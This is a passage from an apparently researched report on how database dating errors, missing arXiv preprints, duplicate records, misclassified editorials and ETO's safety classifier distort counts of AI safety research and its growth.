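| Two or three years later | 2,549 | 0.5% | 20 |
| Four or more years later | 2,069 | 0.4% | 20 |
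| All disagreements | 480,884 | 100% | 394 |

The published table omits the first row, so its figures here are the totals minus the other five rows. The study's text once gives the total as 470,107, but the percentages fit only the larger total.

For each of the 394 sampled articles, the researchers looked up the dates on the journal's website and, where necessary, in the article itself. If one database had the online year and the other the issue year, they treated both as correct. They counted a year as an error if it came from another point in the article's history, such as submission, or if they could not find it on the page or in the PDF.

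Almost all the one-year differences between OpenAlex and Web of Science were legitimate. When OpenAlex is a year earlier, it usually has the online date and Web of Science has the issue date. When OpenAlex is a year later, the reverse is usually true, so neither database always uses the same kind of date. Mongeon and colleagues put the first pattern at nearly 390,000 records and the second at more than 50,000.

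Real errors were concentrated among the records with large differences in publication year. When OpenAlex gave a year two or three years later, half of its years had no visible source and appeared to be wrong. When it gave a year at least three years earlier, 20% did. Web of Science had only four apparent errors in the whole sample.

These error rates come from samples of 20 articles, so "half" means about ten articles and "20%" about four. By the usual calculation of sampling error, the true rates could be 30% to 70% for the first group and 8% to 42% for the second. This uncertainty has little effect on the main result because both groups are small. If half of the 2,549 years in the first group and a fifth of the 1,893 in the second are wrong, there are about 1,650 errors among 5.9 million articles, or 0.03%. Even if OpenAlex were wrong every time the databases differed by two years or more,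 the total would be 29,677 records, or 0.5%.

The method can't detect a wrong year that both databases share, which can happen because both take much of their data from publishers. It also covers only articles in Web of Science's three main journal indexes, and Mongeon and colleagues did not compare disciplines. Much AI research appears first on arXiv and then at conferences, so the share of AI papers with two defensible years is probably well above 8%. ICLR, for example, takes submissions in the autumn and meets the following spring, so a paper posted on arXiv at submission has a preprint date in the year before its conference.

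Legitimate disagreements about publication year still change counts over a fixed period. Leiden University publishes one edition of its university ranking based on Web of Science and another based on OpenAlex. Mongeon and colleagues note that about 0.7 million publications appear only in the Web of Science edition, partly because the two databases put some articles on different sides of the ranking's cut-off years.

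OpenAlex has rebuilt its system since the snapshot in this study. *Walden* (2026) compared versions from September 2025 and February 2026 and found that the number of journal articles in each year from 2018 to 2021 differed by less than 0.25%. This makes a large-scale change in the dates of journal articles unlikely, though equal numbers of articles moving into and out of a year would leave its total unchanged.

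### A 2017 paper that OpenAlex dated 2025

In December 2025, a user of OpenAlex asked on its discussion list why a paper from 2020 cited one listed as from 2025 (Srivatsa, 2025, *Older works referencing newer works*). The cited paper was "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 conference paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. Other users worked out what had happened over the next two days.

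The 2020 paper, in *Nature Communications*, correctly cites the famous paper as a 2017 conference paper, without a DOI because the conference version has none. Someone apparently uploaded copies of the famous paper to LangTaoSha, a Chinese preprint server, without permission. The server registered eight DOIs for it with Crossref and gave the upload date as the publication date. All eight lead to dead pages. OpenAlex attached one of these DOIs to its record of the famous paper and copied Crossref's details for that DOI, so the record then described a preprint from 2025.

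OpenAlex probably chose the bad DOI partly because it prefers Crossref DOIs to DataCite ones when a work has several. The genuine arXiv version of "Attention Is All You Need" has a DataCite DOI, so a DOI that a dubious preprint server registered with Crossref ranks above it. The same mistake could affect any conference paper without its own DOI.

The record had fewer than 7,000 citations in OpenAlex, while Google Scholar, which groups about 70 versions of the paper, showed more than 200,000. One record in the wrong year would barely change a count of papers by year. It does more harm to measures that compare a paper's citations with those of other papers from the same year, such as ETO's citation percentiles and OpenAlex's impact scores. Even with fewer than 7,000 citations, a supposed 2025 preprint would rank far ahead of nearly everything else from that year.

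Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University, who traced much of this chain, also looked at the most cited book chapters that OpenAlex dates to 2025. Most had hundreds or thousands of citations from before 2025, some from 10 or 20 years earlier.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, found an even larger gap when they compared OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, a Chinese database. An article on how genistein, a soybean compound, affects a cell line came out in 2012, according to its journal's website, but OpenAlex dated it 2026. They had no explanation for the error. OpenAlex dated another article 2016 instead of 2015.

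Records with the wrong publication year are rare. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAlex's year agreed with Wanfang's for 98% of 1.39 million matched articles, but they had matched about three-quarters of these articles partly by year, which guaranteed agreement. Among the 282,105 articles matched by DOI alone, the year agreed for 95%. The remaining 5% include ordinary differences between online and issue dates as well as mistakes.

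### Old papers with the date of their digitization

The earliest-date rule also fails when the earliest date on the record is later than the real publication date. Publishers put their archives online in the 2000s, and for many old papers the only date in Crossref is the date of the upload. Shvadron (2024), in *Addressing Misrepresentation of Publication Dates*, compared OpenAlex with its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph, on 193 million articles. Microsoft Academic Graph gave an earlier year for 3.4 million of them (1.7%), and the difference was three years or more for 1.7 million. OpenAlex dated one 1991 conference paper to 2002.

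These papers clustered in certain years, with spikes in 2002 and 2010. Shvadron knew of researchers who had mistaken the spikes for real bursts of publication. Jason Portenoy of OpenAlex replied that date discrepancies affected at most 1% of works and were less of a problem for newer ones, and that a full solution would take some time. Another participant found that Crossref had the 1991 date, but only in the description of the conference volume, which Crossref leaves out of the data format that most users download.

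Counts of AI safety papers usually start in 2017 or later, long after these spikes, so the problem barely affects them. It would affect a longer history of AI research more. For example, ETO runs its classifiers only on papers from 2010 onwards, but a neural network paper from the 1990s recorded under its 2010 digitization date would be included unless another source had the original year.

### Finding wrong years from citations

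Schubert proposed an automatic check. If many papers cite a work before its recorded publication date, the date is probably wrong. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* had already applied this idea to a family of physics journals and found 1,102 citations to papers dated later than the papers citing them.

When a paper appears to cite a later one, either the citing paper's year is too early or the cited paper's year is too late. You can usually tell which by checking the other citations to and from the two papers. Thousands of papers from 2018 to 2024 cite "Attention Is All You Need", so its recorded year of 2025 must be wrong. If one paper dated 2009 cited 30 papers from the 2010s, the 2009 date would probably be wrong.

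The check raises false alarms because researchers cite preprints. OpenAlex dates *AI deception* to 2024, the year of its journal version, so any 2023 paper that cites the preprint would seem to cite work that didn't exist yet. *Assessing the Reliability of Longitudinal Bibliometric Rankings under Incomplete Citation Histories* (2026) reports 38 possible timing inconsistencies in its data and treats them as flags rather than confirmed errors, since early online publication or a later revision by the database could explain them. A stricter version of the check would ignore one-year gaps and require several early citations before flagging a record.

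The test would also miss many real errors. It can't flag a work that nobody has cited, and most new safety papers have few citations. It also requires the citing papers to have reference lists, and more than 60% of the papers in OpenAlex have none, according to *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025). That study deleted citations to later papers before its main analysis, then repeated the analysis with them included as a check. Deleting these citations makes the citation network consistent but doesn't correct the wrong publication years.

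The discussion of "Attention Is All You Need" ended on 18 December 2025 with no report of a correction, and nobody from OpenAlex took part. The repairs that OpenAlex highlighted for the first quarter of 2026 included affiliations, abstracts and repository names, but not dates. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) listed one date fix among its next tasks, which was to blank out any publication year after 2026. That rule would not fix either of the worst examples, a 2012 article dated 2026 and a 2017 paper dated 2025.

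Users can't edit dates in OpenAlex. It tells them to check Crossref first, because corrections made there reach OpenAlex automatically. Otherwise, it tells them to file a ticket with the record's identifier, the correct value and a link to the evidence. For "Attention Is All You Need", a ticket is the only real option, because Crossref's date may be accurate for the upload, and the mistake is attaching that upload to the 2017 paper.

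### When early dates change the growth rate

These rare errors matter much less to a growth rate than ordinary one-year differences, which affect millions of papers. Even those differences usually cancel out. Suppose researchers publish *N* papers in a given year, the number grows by a constant factor *g* every year, and a database dates a fraction *q* of each year's papers one year early. The count for that year loses *qN* papers and gains *qgN* from the next year.

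Recorded count = *N* − *qN* + *qgN* = *N*(1 − *q* + *qg*)

The expression in brackets is the same every year, so it cancels when one year's count is divided by another's, and the growth factor stays at *g*.

ETO's figures imply that safety papers grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year between 2017 and 2022. AI research as a whole grew by a factor of about 1.17 a year. If *q* is 8%, a round number slightly above the 6.6% of articles that OpenAlex dates exactly one year before Web of Science does, the yearly counts are 2.6% too high for safety and 1.4% too high for AI research as a whole. Safety's share of AI research would then appear to be 3.24% instead of 3.20%.

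The same reasoning applies to other dating errors. A paper dated two years early is counted in a year whose total is smaller by a factor of *g*², and a paper dated a year late is counted in one whose total is larger by a factor of *g*. If each kind of error affects the same fraction of papers every year, all the counts change by the same factor and the growth rate does not change.

The fraction *q* could change over time, for example if more authors began to post preprints. The measured growth factor would then be the true one times (1 − *q*₁ + *q*₁*g*)/(1 − *q*₀ + *q*₀*g*), where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the values of *q* in the first and last years. If *q* rose from 8% to 30%, ETO's growth factor of 4.15 would become about 4.44, a fairly small error for such a large change in *q*.

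The errors don't cancel if growth is uneven. The three-conference study found 101 safety papers in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Those years are reliable because they come from the conferences themselves, but the counts can illustrate how a database with an earliest-date rule would distort a sudden rise. At *q* = 8%, the 2023 count would lose 8 papers and gain 30 from 2024, raising it to about 123.

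| | True years | 8% dated a year early | 30% dated a year early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 123 | 182 |
| 2024 | 370 | 400 | 482 |
| 2025 | 744 | 684 | 521 |
| Growth factor, 2023 to 2024 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Growth factor, 2024 to 2025 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Growth factor, 2023 to 2025 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 shrinks because part of the increase appears a year early. Safety's share of conference papers in 2023 would also rise, from 1.5% to 1.8% at *q* = 8%, because safety papers grew far faster than AI papers overall.

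The 2025 row shows a different error, which affects the last year of any series. That year loses papers to the year before but gains none from the year after, because the set has no 2026 papers. Even with steady growth, a last year that is 8% short would cut ETO's growth factor from 4.15 to 3.72, or from 315% growth to 272%.

The size of this loss depends on how the analyst builds the set of papers. OpenAlex and the Merged Academic Corpus include papers as soon as they appear online, so many papers due in next year's issues are already there and offset the loss. Almost none of the loss is offset if the analyst starts from a list of papers formally published by a certain date and takes their years from one of these databases.

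Wrong publication years distort measured growth most when the first year has few papers. The three-conference study found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, an 83-fold increase. If a database dated 3 of the 2019 papers 2025, the same kind of mistake as with "Attention Is All You Need", the counts would be 6 and 747, and the growth would be about 125-fold. If it dated 3 of the 2025 papers 2019, the counts would be 12 and 741, and the growth would be about 62-fold. If the first year had 500 papers, either mistake would change the growth factor by about 1%.

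## Missing preprints and duplicate records

Missing records lower the total number of papers and duplicates raise it, so the two errors can offset each other in that count. But if a database lacks papers from the early years and has more duplicates in the later ones, both errors make growth look faster than it was.

### The arXiv gap in OpenAlex

Miura (2025), a researcher at the University of Tokyo, reported on OpenAlex's discussion list in November that the database lacked a large part of arXiv. OpenAlex held more than 98% of the papers with DOIs from most preprint servers, but it was missing about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, 37% of those in quantitative biology and 74% of those in astrophysics. Most of the missing papers dated from 2007 to 2021. AI preprints mostly fall under computer science, so the 24% figure is the most relevant to AI safety.

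Miura suspected that DOIs were the cause. arXiv began assigning them to new papers in January 2022 and only later began registering its roughly 2 million older ones. A database that finds new works mainly through DOI registrations would include nearly everything from 2022 onwards but would need another source for earlier papers. This explains why the gap ends in 2021, but not why it starts in 2007, since arXiv opened in 1991 and its early papers had no arXiv DOIs either. arXiv changed the format of its paper numbers in 2007, so a mistake in how OpenAlex handles the newer numbers may be part of the cause.

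Two other measurements differ from the 24% and from each other. *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (Miura and Sakata, 2025) matched only 66.8% of 637,944 arXiv papers from 2015–2019 to records in OpenAlex's 1 May 2025 snapshot. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) matched 97.4% of 2.63 million arXiv preprints.

The 2025 and 2026 papers almost certainly used the same OpenAlex snapshot, so the difference between them must come mostly from how they matched records, not from OpenAlex filling the gap in between. Both used a 1 May snapshot, and Miura and Sakata expected the 2026 paper's to cover publications up to the end of 2024. The 2026 paper matched by DOI, and arXiv lists the DOI of the published version when an author supplies it. A preprint could therefore match through its journal article even if OpenAlex had no arXiv copy. The 2025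 paper also used the PDF's address and whether OpenAlex gave arXiv as the work's primary location, and it kept only works that OpenAlex classifies as articles.

So OpenAlex may often lack the arXiv copy of a work it does hold, or file the preprint under the journal's record. Summers (2024), in *Record location linking*, describes a single work filed this way, with both an article in *Contemporary Mathematics* and an arXiv preprint as its locations. The astrophysics figure also supports this reading, because astronomers publish most of their papers in journals that register DOIs, and OpenAlex is unlikely to lack three-quarters of the field. Computer science had the smallest gap of the three fields, although it is the one where many papers go to conferences that don't register DOIs. If this reading is right, 24% is roughly the upper limit on the share of computer science works that OpenAlex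 lacked altogether, and the true share could be a few percent.

Since then, OpenAlex (2026) has reported adding 192 million works in the last quarter of 2025 from repositories and from DataCite, where arXiv registers its papers. In early 2026 it also corrected 44 million works that it had attributed to the wrong repository. Any arXiv papers among them would have been missing from a search limited to arXiv. Its task list that spring still included arXiv bugs, such as missing PDFs and problems with the copies it harvests directly from arXiv. Nobody seems to have repeated Miura's count on the rebuilt database, so it is not known whether the gap has closed.

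### What a gap in the early years does to growth

Suppose researchers published 1,000 safety papers in 2018 and 3,130 in 2023, a growth factor of 3.13. The table shows what a database would show with different gaps in its coverage.

| Missing in 2018 | Missing in 2023 | Count for 2018 | Count for 2023 | Measured growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | 3,130 | 3.13 |
| 24% | 24% | 760 | 2,379 | 3.13 |
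| 24% | None | 760 | 3,130 | 4.12 |
| 12% | None | 880 | 3,130 | 3.56 |
| 2.6% | None | 974 | 3,130 | 3.21 |

If Miura's 24% were missing from the first year and nothing from the last, true growth of 213% would appear as 312%, the figure ETO published for 2018–2023. The last row uses the share of preprints that Miura and Sakata failed to match in 2026, which makes the error negligible. An analyst who relies on OpenAlex alone therefore needs to know which measurement is closer to the truth, because a third of the reported growth may be due to missing records.

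The choice of years matters as much as the size of the gap. A count from 2012 to 2020 would be safe because both years fall inside the gap. ETO's three windows all start inside the gap and end after it.

On a yearly chart, the whole error would appear in a single year's growth. A field that grows by a factor of 3.13 over five years grows by about 26% a year. If 24% of papers were missing in every year up to 2021 and none afterwards, the chart would show 26% growth each year except between 2021 and 2022, when it would show 65%. Because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a reader could easily mistake that jump for the start of a boom in safety research.

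Databases would understate safety's share of AI research in the early years if missing preprints made up a larger fraction of safety papers than of other AI papers. That seems likely, because a tumor-detection paper in a medical journal, for example, has a DOI whether or not it is on arXiv. If a database held 76% of safety papers and 90% of all AI papers in 2018, a true share of 2% would appear as 1.7%.

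Papers missing from OpenAlex affect ETO's figures less than a count from OpenAlex alone, because the Merged Academic Corpus also gets arXiv's records directly and through Semantic Scholar. The missing papers should therefore have little effect on ETO's growth factor of 4.12, but they might affect its country tables. arXiv's records seldom include authors' employers, so a paper that OpenAlex lacks could count towards the world total without counting for any country.

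### Safety work outside the databases

Some kinds of safety research never appear on arXiv or get a DOI. Databases also have incomplete records for recent years and thin coverage of Chinese-language journals, but those gaps affect all AI research.

Conference papers are the best-measured case. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (November 2026) reports that 79.4% to 84.2% of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers in Semantic Scholar from 2022 to 2024 have an arXiv identifier, depending on the conference and year. Roughly a fifth therefore have no known arXiv version, though some of these probably have one that Semantic Scholar failed to link. The fraction barely changes over the three years, so a count from arXiv alone would be too low but would get the growth of conference work about right. These papers are all in Semantic Scholar, so they should also be in the Merged Academic Corpus.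 OpenAlex is more likely to lack the ones without DOIs.

Workshop papers are harder to count. Many workshops attached to the big conferences publish no formal proceedings, so that authors can submit the same work to a main conference later. A workshop paper may exist only on the site that handled its reviews. A database will include it only if it later appears on arXiv or at a conference, and will record the later date.

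AI companies publish part of their safety research as reports on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues had to add papers from OpenAI and Anthropic by hand when they studied companies' research on AI safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected items directly from the companies' sites. These included 59 research posts from OpenAI, dating back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time, which rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

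Finke openly doubted how well these numbers measure the companies' priorities. The confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, and a post on a company's front page differs from an entry in a paper index. Readers of the LessWrong cross-post pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, alignment.anthropic.com, which Finke's program did not read. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. If Anthropic had moved its safety posts there over the years, the count would show a decline even if its output stayed constant.

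AI safety research also appears on web forums. The main one is the Alignment Forum, where researchers post arguments, early results and sometimes full studies on how to keep AI systems' goals in line with people's intentions. When Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed people in the field in 2022, about half called it their main platform for sharing research. No bibliographic database treats its posts as papers, and no published count seems to classify them in a way that allows comparison with counts of papers. Classifying them would be difficult because they range from a paragraph of speculation to work as substantial as a conference paper.

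### Do these gaps understate safety's share?

Work on the risks of advanced AI appears on forums, company websites and workshop pages more often than AI research in general does, so databases probably include a smaller fraction of it. Its measured share of AI research would then be too low.

The size of this error depends on the definition of safety. Raising ETO's share for 2019–2024 from 3.0% to 3.5% would take about 9,000 more safety works, assuming the rest of AI gained none. Even if all 378 items in Finke's three lists were safety papers missing from ETO's corpus, they would add less than 0.7% to the safety count. There are more forum posts, but ETO excludes some kinds of work, such as research agendas, so many posts would not count even if a database included them. Most of ETO's safety total is work on subjects such as robustness, bias and explainability, which researchers publish in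 the usual venues.

A stronger argument on the other side is that if companies publish most of their safety research and little of their capabilities research, a count of publications overstates safety's share of the research they do. One commenter on Finke's post pointed out that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, while many still publish safety work, and thought this made the question unanswerable from public data. ETO acknowledges that its corpus leaves out unpublished commercial and military work, and that it cannot know how much there is.

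Databases that miss forum posts and web reports probably make safety's share of *public* AI research look slightly too small. But because companies leave some capabilities work unpublished, any such figure is too large as an estimate of safety's share of *all* AI research, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much. More complete databases would not solve this second problem, which affects anyone who cites 2% or 3% as a measure of the companies' effort.

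For counts that define AI safety narrowly, missing work distorts growth more than share. In 2019, the first year of the three-conference study, people were already working on AI alignment, and many posted their results on the Alignment Forum, which had opened the year before. Part of the growth in conference papers therefore comes from the field moving to conferences. As an invented example, suppose the forum carried 200 research-quality posts in 2019 and 600 in 2025. Adding them to the study's 9 and 744 papers would give 209 and 1,344, a rise of about sixfold instead of 83-fold.

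### How the Merged Academic Corpus removes duplicates

Combining several sources fills gaps in a count but also adds duplicate records of the same paper, which a database then has to match. Authors can tell arXiv where their paper was published, but many never do. According to arXiv's own data, 46.5% of its preprints later appeared in a journal, while Miura and Sakata put the figure at 69.6% after comparing titles and first authors. By their estimate, arXiv's records lack the link for about a third of the preprints that have a published version.

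Journal publishers also often fail to link articles to their preprints. Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* reports that publishers had supplied only 296,000 of 642,000 known links. Crossref found most of the rest with a matching program. On test data, 99% of the program's matches were correct, and it found 95% of the true pairs. The program covers only preprints that servers register with Crossref, which excludes those on arXiv.

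ETO does its own matching with the rules described earlier. It merges two records if they share two of four fields (title, abstract, reference list and DOI), or one of the four plus the year or the authors' last names. Two empty fields don't count as a match. ETO first sets aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI appears more than ten times in the corpus, because such records tend to be short or generic and would cause many false matches.

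ETO looks for nearly identical text among records from the same year. It joins each record's title and abstract and converts them into a short numerical fingerprint, so that similar texts get similar fingerprints. It merges two records if their fingerprints differ in at most two places.

ETO chose these rules by testing variants on pairs of records that people had already judged to be duplicates or not. Its documentation gives no error rate for the final version, but judging by the rules, it probably merges some different papers and misses some duplicates.

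ETO will merge some distinct papers, which lowers the count. A shared title and year are enough for a merge, so two unrelated 2023 papers with the same short title would become one, unless the title is so common that ETO sets it aside. Because ETO ignores numbers in titles, it would also merge "Report 2024" and "Report 2025" by the same authors.

Read literally, the rule for setting aside common titles would leave all copies of a paper unmerged if its title occurs more than ten times in the corpus. This could happen to famous papers. "Attention Is All You Need" had eight spurious DOIs from a Chinese preprint server alone, on top of its genuine copies in several sources. Few papers have more than ten copies, so the effect on a total is tiny, but it could split the citations of some of the most cited work in the field.

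### A preprint with a new title

Authors often revise a paper between the preprint and the published version, and reviewers sometimes ask them to change the title. For example, a paper might appear on arXiv in January and at ICML in July, with a separate proceedings entry that has no DOI. The table applies ETO's rules to these two records.

| What differs between the two records | Do they merge? | Why |
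|---|---|---|
| Title only | Yes | The abstracts match, and so do the authors and the year |
| Abstract only | Yes | The titles match, and so do the authors and the year |
| Title, and the published record has no abstract | Only if the reference lists match | No other field is left to compare |
| Title and a sentence of the abstract | Probably only if the reference lists match | The fingerprints would probably differ in more than two places |
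| Title and most of the abstract | Only if the reference lists match | Authors and year are not enough by themselves |

A new title alone doesn't stop the rules from matching two versions of a paper, but a new title with an edited or missing abstract usually does. Comparing reference lists helps little, because authors add references as they revise and sources extract them differently from the same PDF. Missing abstracts are common in the corpus. Van Eck and Waltman found that SSRN, a preprint server popular with social scientists and lawyers, deposits no abstracts with Crossref. A working paper on AI policy that changes its title after appearing there may therefore be counted twice.

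The paper on insecure code mentioned earlier shows how much looser a rule would have to be to catch such cases. Its preprint was called "Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs", and the *Nature* version "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment". Miura and Sakata match papers that have the same first author and similar titles. They score similarity by doubling the number of shared words and dividing by the total number of words in both titles, and they require a score above 0.3. These titles have 9 and 12 words and share three ("narrow", "can" and "misalignment"), so they score 6/21, or 0.29, and just miss the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would match them, but would also match many different papers by the same first author.

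OpenAlex sometimes fails to merge duplicate records even when they are easy to match. Srivatsa (2025) asked why OpenAlex had no PDF for a preprint, and another user found that it listed the SSRN and arXiv copies as separate works. Both had the same title, authors and year, so ETO's rules would have merged them. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with two OpenAlex records, one of which gave the place of publication as PubMed, which indexes papers but doesn't publish them. Some preprint servers register a new DOI for each revision of a paper, whereas arXiv keeps one DOI for all versions.

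The effect of duplicate records depends on how the rate of duplication changes over time. Suppose a fraction *d* of papers gets a second record one year later, in a field that grows by a factor *g* each year. Each year's count is then too high by *d*/*g*, and if *d* is constant, measured growth is unaffected. With *d* at 5% and the growth rates that ETO's figures imply, the counts would be 3.8% too high for safety and 4.3% too high for AI as a whole, so a safety share of 3.20% would be measured as 3.18%.

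A rising duplicate rate would distort measured growth more, and it is plausible because more authors now post preprints and the databases draw on more repositories. If 2% of papers were counted twice in the first year and 8% in the last, a true growth factor of 3.13 would be measured as 3.31. If OpenAlex also lacked 24% of the first year's papers, the measured factor would be 4.36. Nobody has measured the duplicate rate among safety papers. An analyst could start with a dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, that lists papers accepted at ICML and gives the arXiv number of each known preprint. The analyst could then look up both versions of each paper in a database and count how often they are recorded as separate works.

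### Editorials, letters and corrections

A database can also contain too many records because it includes publications that aren't research papers. Journals publish editorials, book reviews, letters and correction notices alongside their articles, and most of these have DOIs. Mongeon and colleagues compared how OpenAlex and Web of Science classify 6.6 million records from 2021–2023 and found 303,582 that were classified as articles or reviews in OpenAlex but not in Web of Science. They checked 645 of these by hand and found that OpenAlex had misclassified 603 (93.5%).

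| Type in Web of Science | Records | Checked | OpenAlex wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial material | 161,628 | 350 | 88% |
| Book review | 67,435 | 146 | 100% |
| Letter | 30,699 | 65 | 100% |
| Correction | 19,303 | 40 | 100% |
| News item | 11,336 | 23 | 100% |
| Biographical item | 5,941 | 11 | 100% |
| Retraction | 3,727 | 7 | 100% |
| Other | 3,513 | 3 | 100% |

Disagreements in the other direction were far rarer. Web of Science classified 8,998 items as articles or reviews that OpenAlex did not, and its label was wrong for 69% of the 584 that the researchers checked. They also set aside the roughly 117,000 meeting abstracts in Web of Science, because OpenAlex deliberately classifies conference material as articles. Counting every OpenAlex article as a full paper would also include these abstracts.

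If the 93.5% holds for all 303,582 items, OpenAlex wrongly classified about 284,000 of them as articles or reviews. That is 4.5% of everything it put in those two classes, in a set restricted to the well-run journals that Web of Science covers.

The 2025 rebuild does not seem to have fixed this. *Walden* reports 216,188 journal editorials for 2018–2024 before the rebuild and 215,199 after it. If OpenAlex had reclassified even the misfiled editorials from 2021–2023 as editorials, the count would have risen by well over 100,000.

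For safety research, the effect depends on how much journals write about AI risk outside their research pages. A safety classifier would probably accept the title of an editorial such as "Keeping AI safe", and editorials often have no abstract to show that they aren't research. The classifier would probably also accept a notice titled "Correction to" followed by a safety paper's title. ETO's rules would not merge that notice with the original paper, because the titles differ. Journals very likely ran more editorials on AI risk in 2023 than in 2018, which would inflate both safety's share and its growth. If such items added 1% to the safety count in the first year and 5% in the last, a growth factor of 4.12 would appear as 4.28.

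## Classifiers that decide which papers are about safety

Even if a database listed every paper exactly once and under the right year, an analyst would still have to decide which papers are about safety. ETO's classifier is the most important program for doing this because the 2% figure depends on it. ETO has documented the classifier in enough detail for outsiders to calculate several things that ETO has not published.

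### How ETO built its classifier

ETO first collected papers that might be about safety, drawing on AI papers from its own corpus and recent papers from safety-related conferences, workshops and repositories. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them and labelled each as about safety or not. Other researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ETO's parent, then independently labelled 256 of these papers and agreed with the staff on 75%.

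Two trained readers disagreed about 64 of 256 papers and agreed on the other 75%, but some of that agreement was due to chance. The classifier's scores imply that about 31% of the papers were safety papers, and two readers who each picked 31% of the papers at random would agree on 57% of them. On the chance-corrected scale used in Silva and Oduro's checks, 75% agreement is about 0.42.

Hand-labelling is slow, so ETO used weak supervision, which replaces most hand-labelling with rough rules. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers to the labelled ones, then used 15% of the combined set to develop the rules, 15% to test the finished classifier and 70% to train it.

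ETO ended up with 83 rules. Sixty-nine look for particular words or patterns in the title, abstract or venue name, or check whether the publication year falls within a certain range. The other 14 check whether the paper belongs to a group of papers with similar wording. A hypothetical rule might label any paper with "adversarial examples" in the title as safety, and another might label any paper with "tumor segmentation" in the title as not safety. A rule that doesn't apply to a paper leaves it unlabelled. Of the development papers, 99% matched at least one rule, the average paper matched 5.3, and 10.5% received contradictory labels.

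A commercial platform, Snorkel Flow, combined the results of the rules into one "weak" label for each paper. ETO then trained the final classifier on these labels using logistic regression, which gives each feature of a paper a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. Because the labels came only from the rules, the classifier will label a paper on a safety problem that no rule covers as safety research only if its vocabulary resembles that of the papers the rules caught.

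ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development papers. Precision depends on the share of papers that are about safety. A rule whose matches are correct 74% of the time when 31% of papers are about safety would be correct only about 11% of the time when 2% are, if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

### What the scores leave open

The 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall given earlier were measured on the test papers. ETO also published two combined scores, which make it possible to work out the makeup of the test set.

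The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. For a given class, it is twice the number of papers correctly assigned to that class, divided by that same doubled number plus the number of false positives and false negatives. ETO reports an F1 of 76.3% for safety papers and an average of 82.5% across the safety and non-safety classes, so the F1 for non-safety papers is 2 × 82.5 − 76.3 = 88.7%.

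For every 100 safety papers in the test set, the classifier finds 80 and misses 20. Given its precision of 73.1%, it must also wrongly label about 29 other papers as safety papers. Given its F1 of 88.7% on the non-safety class, it must correctly reject about 195.

| | Labelled "safety" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other papers | 29 | 195 | 224 |

Safety papers therefore made up 31% of the test set (100 of every 324), and the false-positive rate was 13% (29 of 224). Both figures are calculated from ETO's published scores, and rounding in those scores barely changes them. The table also shows that the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the test papers, more often than CSET's other researchers did. Either the 256 papers those researchers read were unusually hard, or the classifier had learned some of the staff's own habits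 of judgment.

The false-positive rate across all AI research must be far lower than 13%. If 2% of AI papers were about safety, a classifier with a 13% rate would label about 14% of all AI papers as safety, but ETO's classifier labels only 2%. The rate was probably higher on ETO's test set because many of its non-safety papers were close to being about safety, while most AI papers are about things like crop yields or speech recognition and are easy to reject.

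Let *f* be the share of AI papers that the classifier labels as safety, *s* the true share, *r* the classifier's recall and *q* its false-positive rate. The labelled papers are the safety papers that the classifier finds plus the other papers that it wrongly accepts, so *f* = *rs* + *q*(1 − *s*). The true share is therefore *s* = (*f* − *q*)/(*r* − *q*).

*f* = *rs* + *q*(1 − *s*)

Rearranging this gives the true share.

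*s* = (*f* − *q*) / (*r* − *q*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The table shows the results with ETO's recall of 79.8% and labelled shares of 2% (the published figure) and 3% (the figure implied by ETO's newest tables).

| False-positive rate | True share if 2% labelled | Precision if 2% labelled | True share if 3% labelled |
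|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 100% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% | 2.5% |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 5% | 1.4% |

These shares are also calculated from published figures, and nobody has measured which row is right. Accepting ETO's reported precision means choosing the 0.5% row, but the rate could be several times higher or lower without visibly changing the published scores. At a rate of 1% across the roughly 1.8 million AI papers of 2019–2024, about 18,000 of the roughly 56,000 papers counted as safety research would be mislabeled.

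Recall matters less. If ETO split its hand-labelled papers in the same proportions as the rest, about 420 of them were in the test set, including about 130 on safety. A sample of that size puts recall between roughly 73% and 87%. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the true share would fall only from 2.1% at the lowest recall in that range to 1.7% at the highest. Recall could also differ outside the test set, since the subject of a safety paper is probably clearer at a safety workshop than in an engineering journal.

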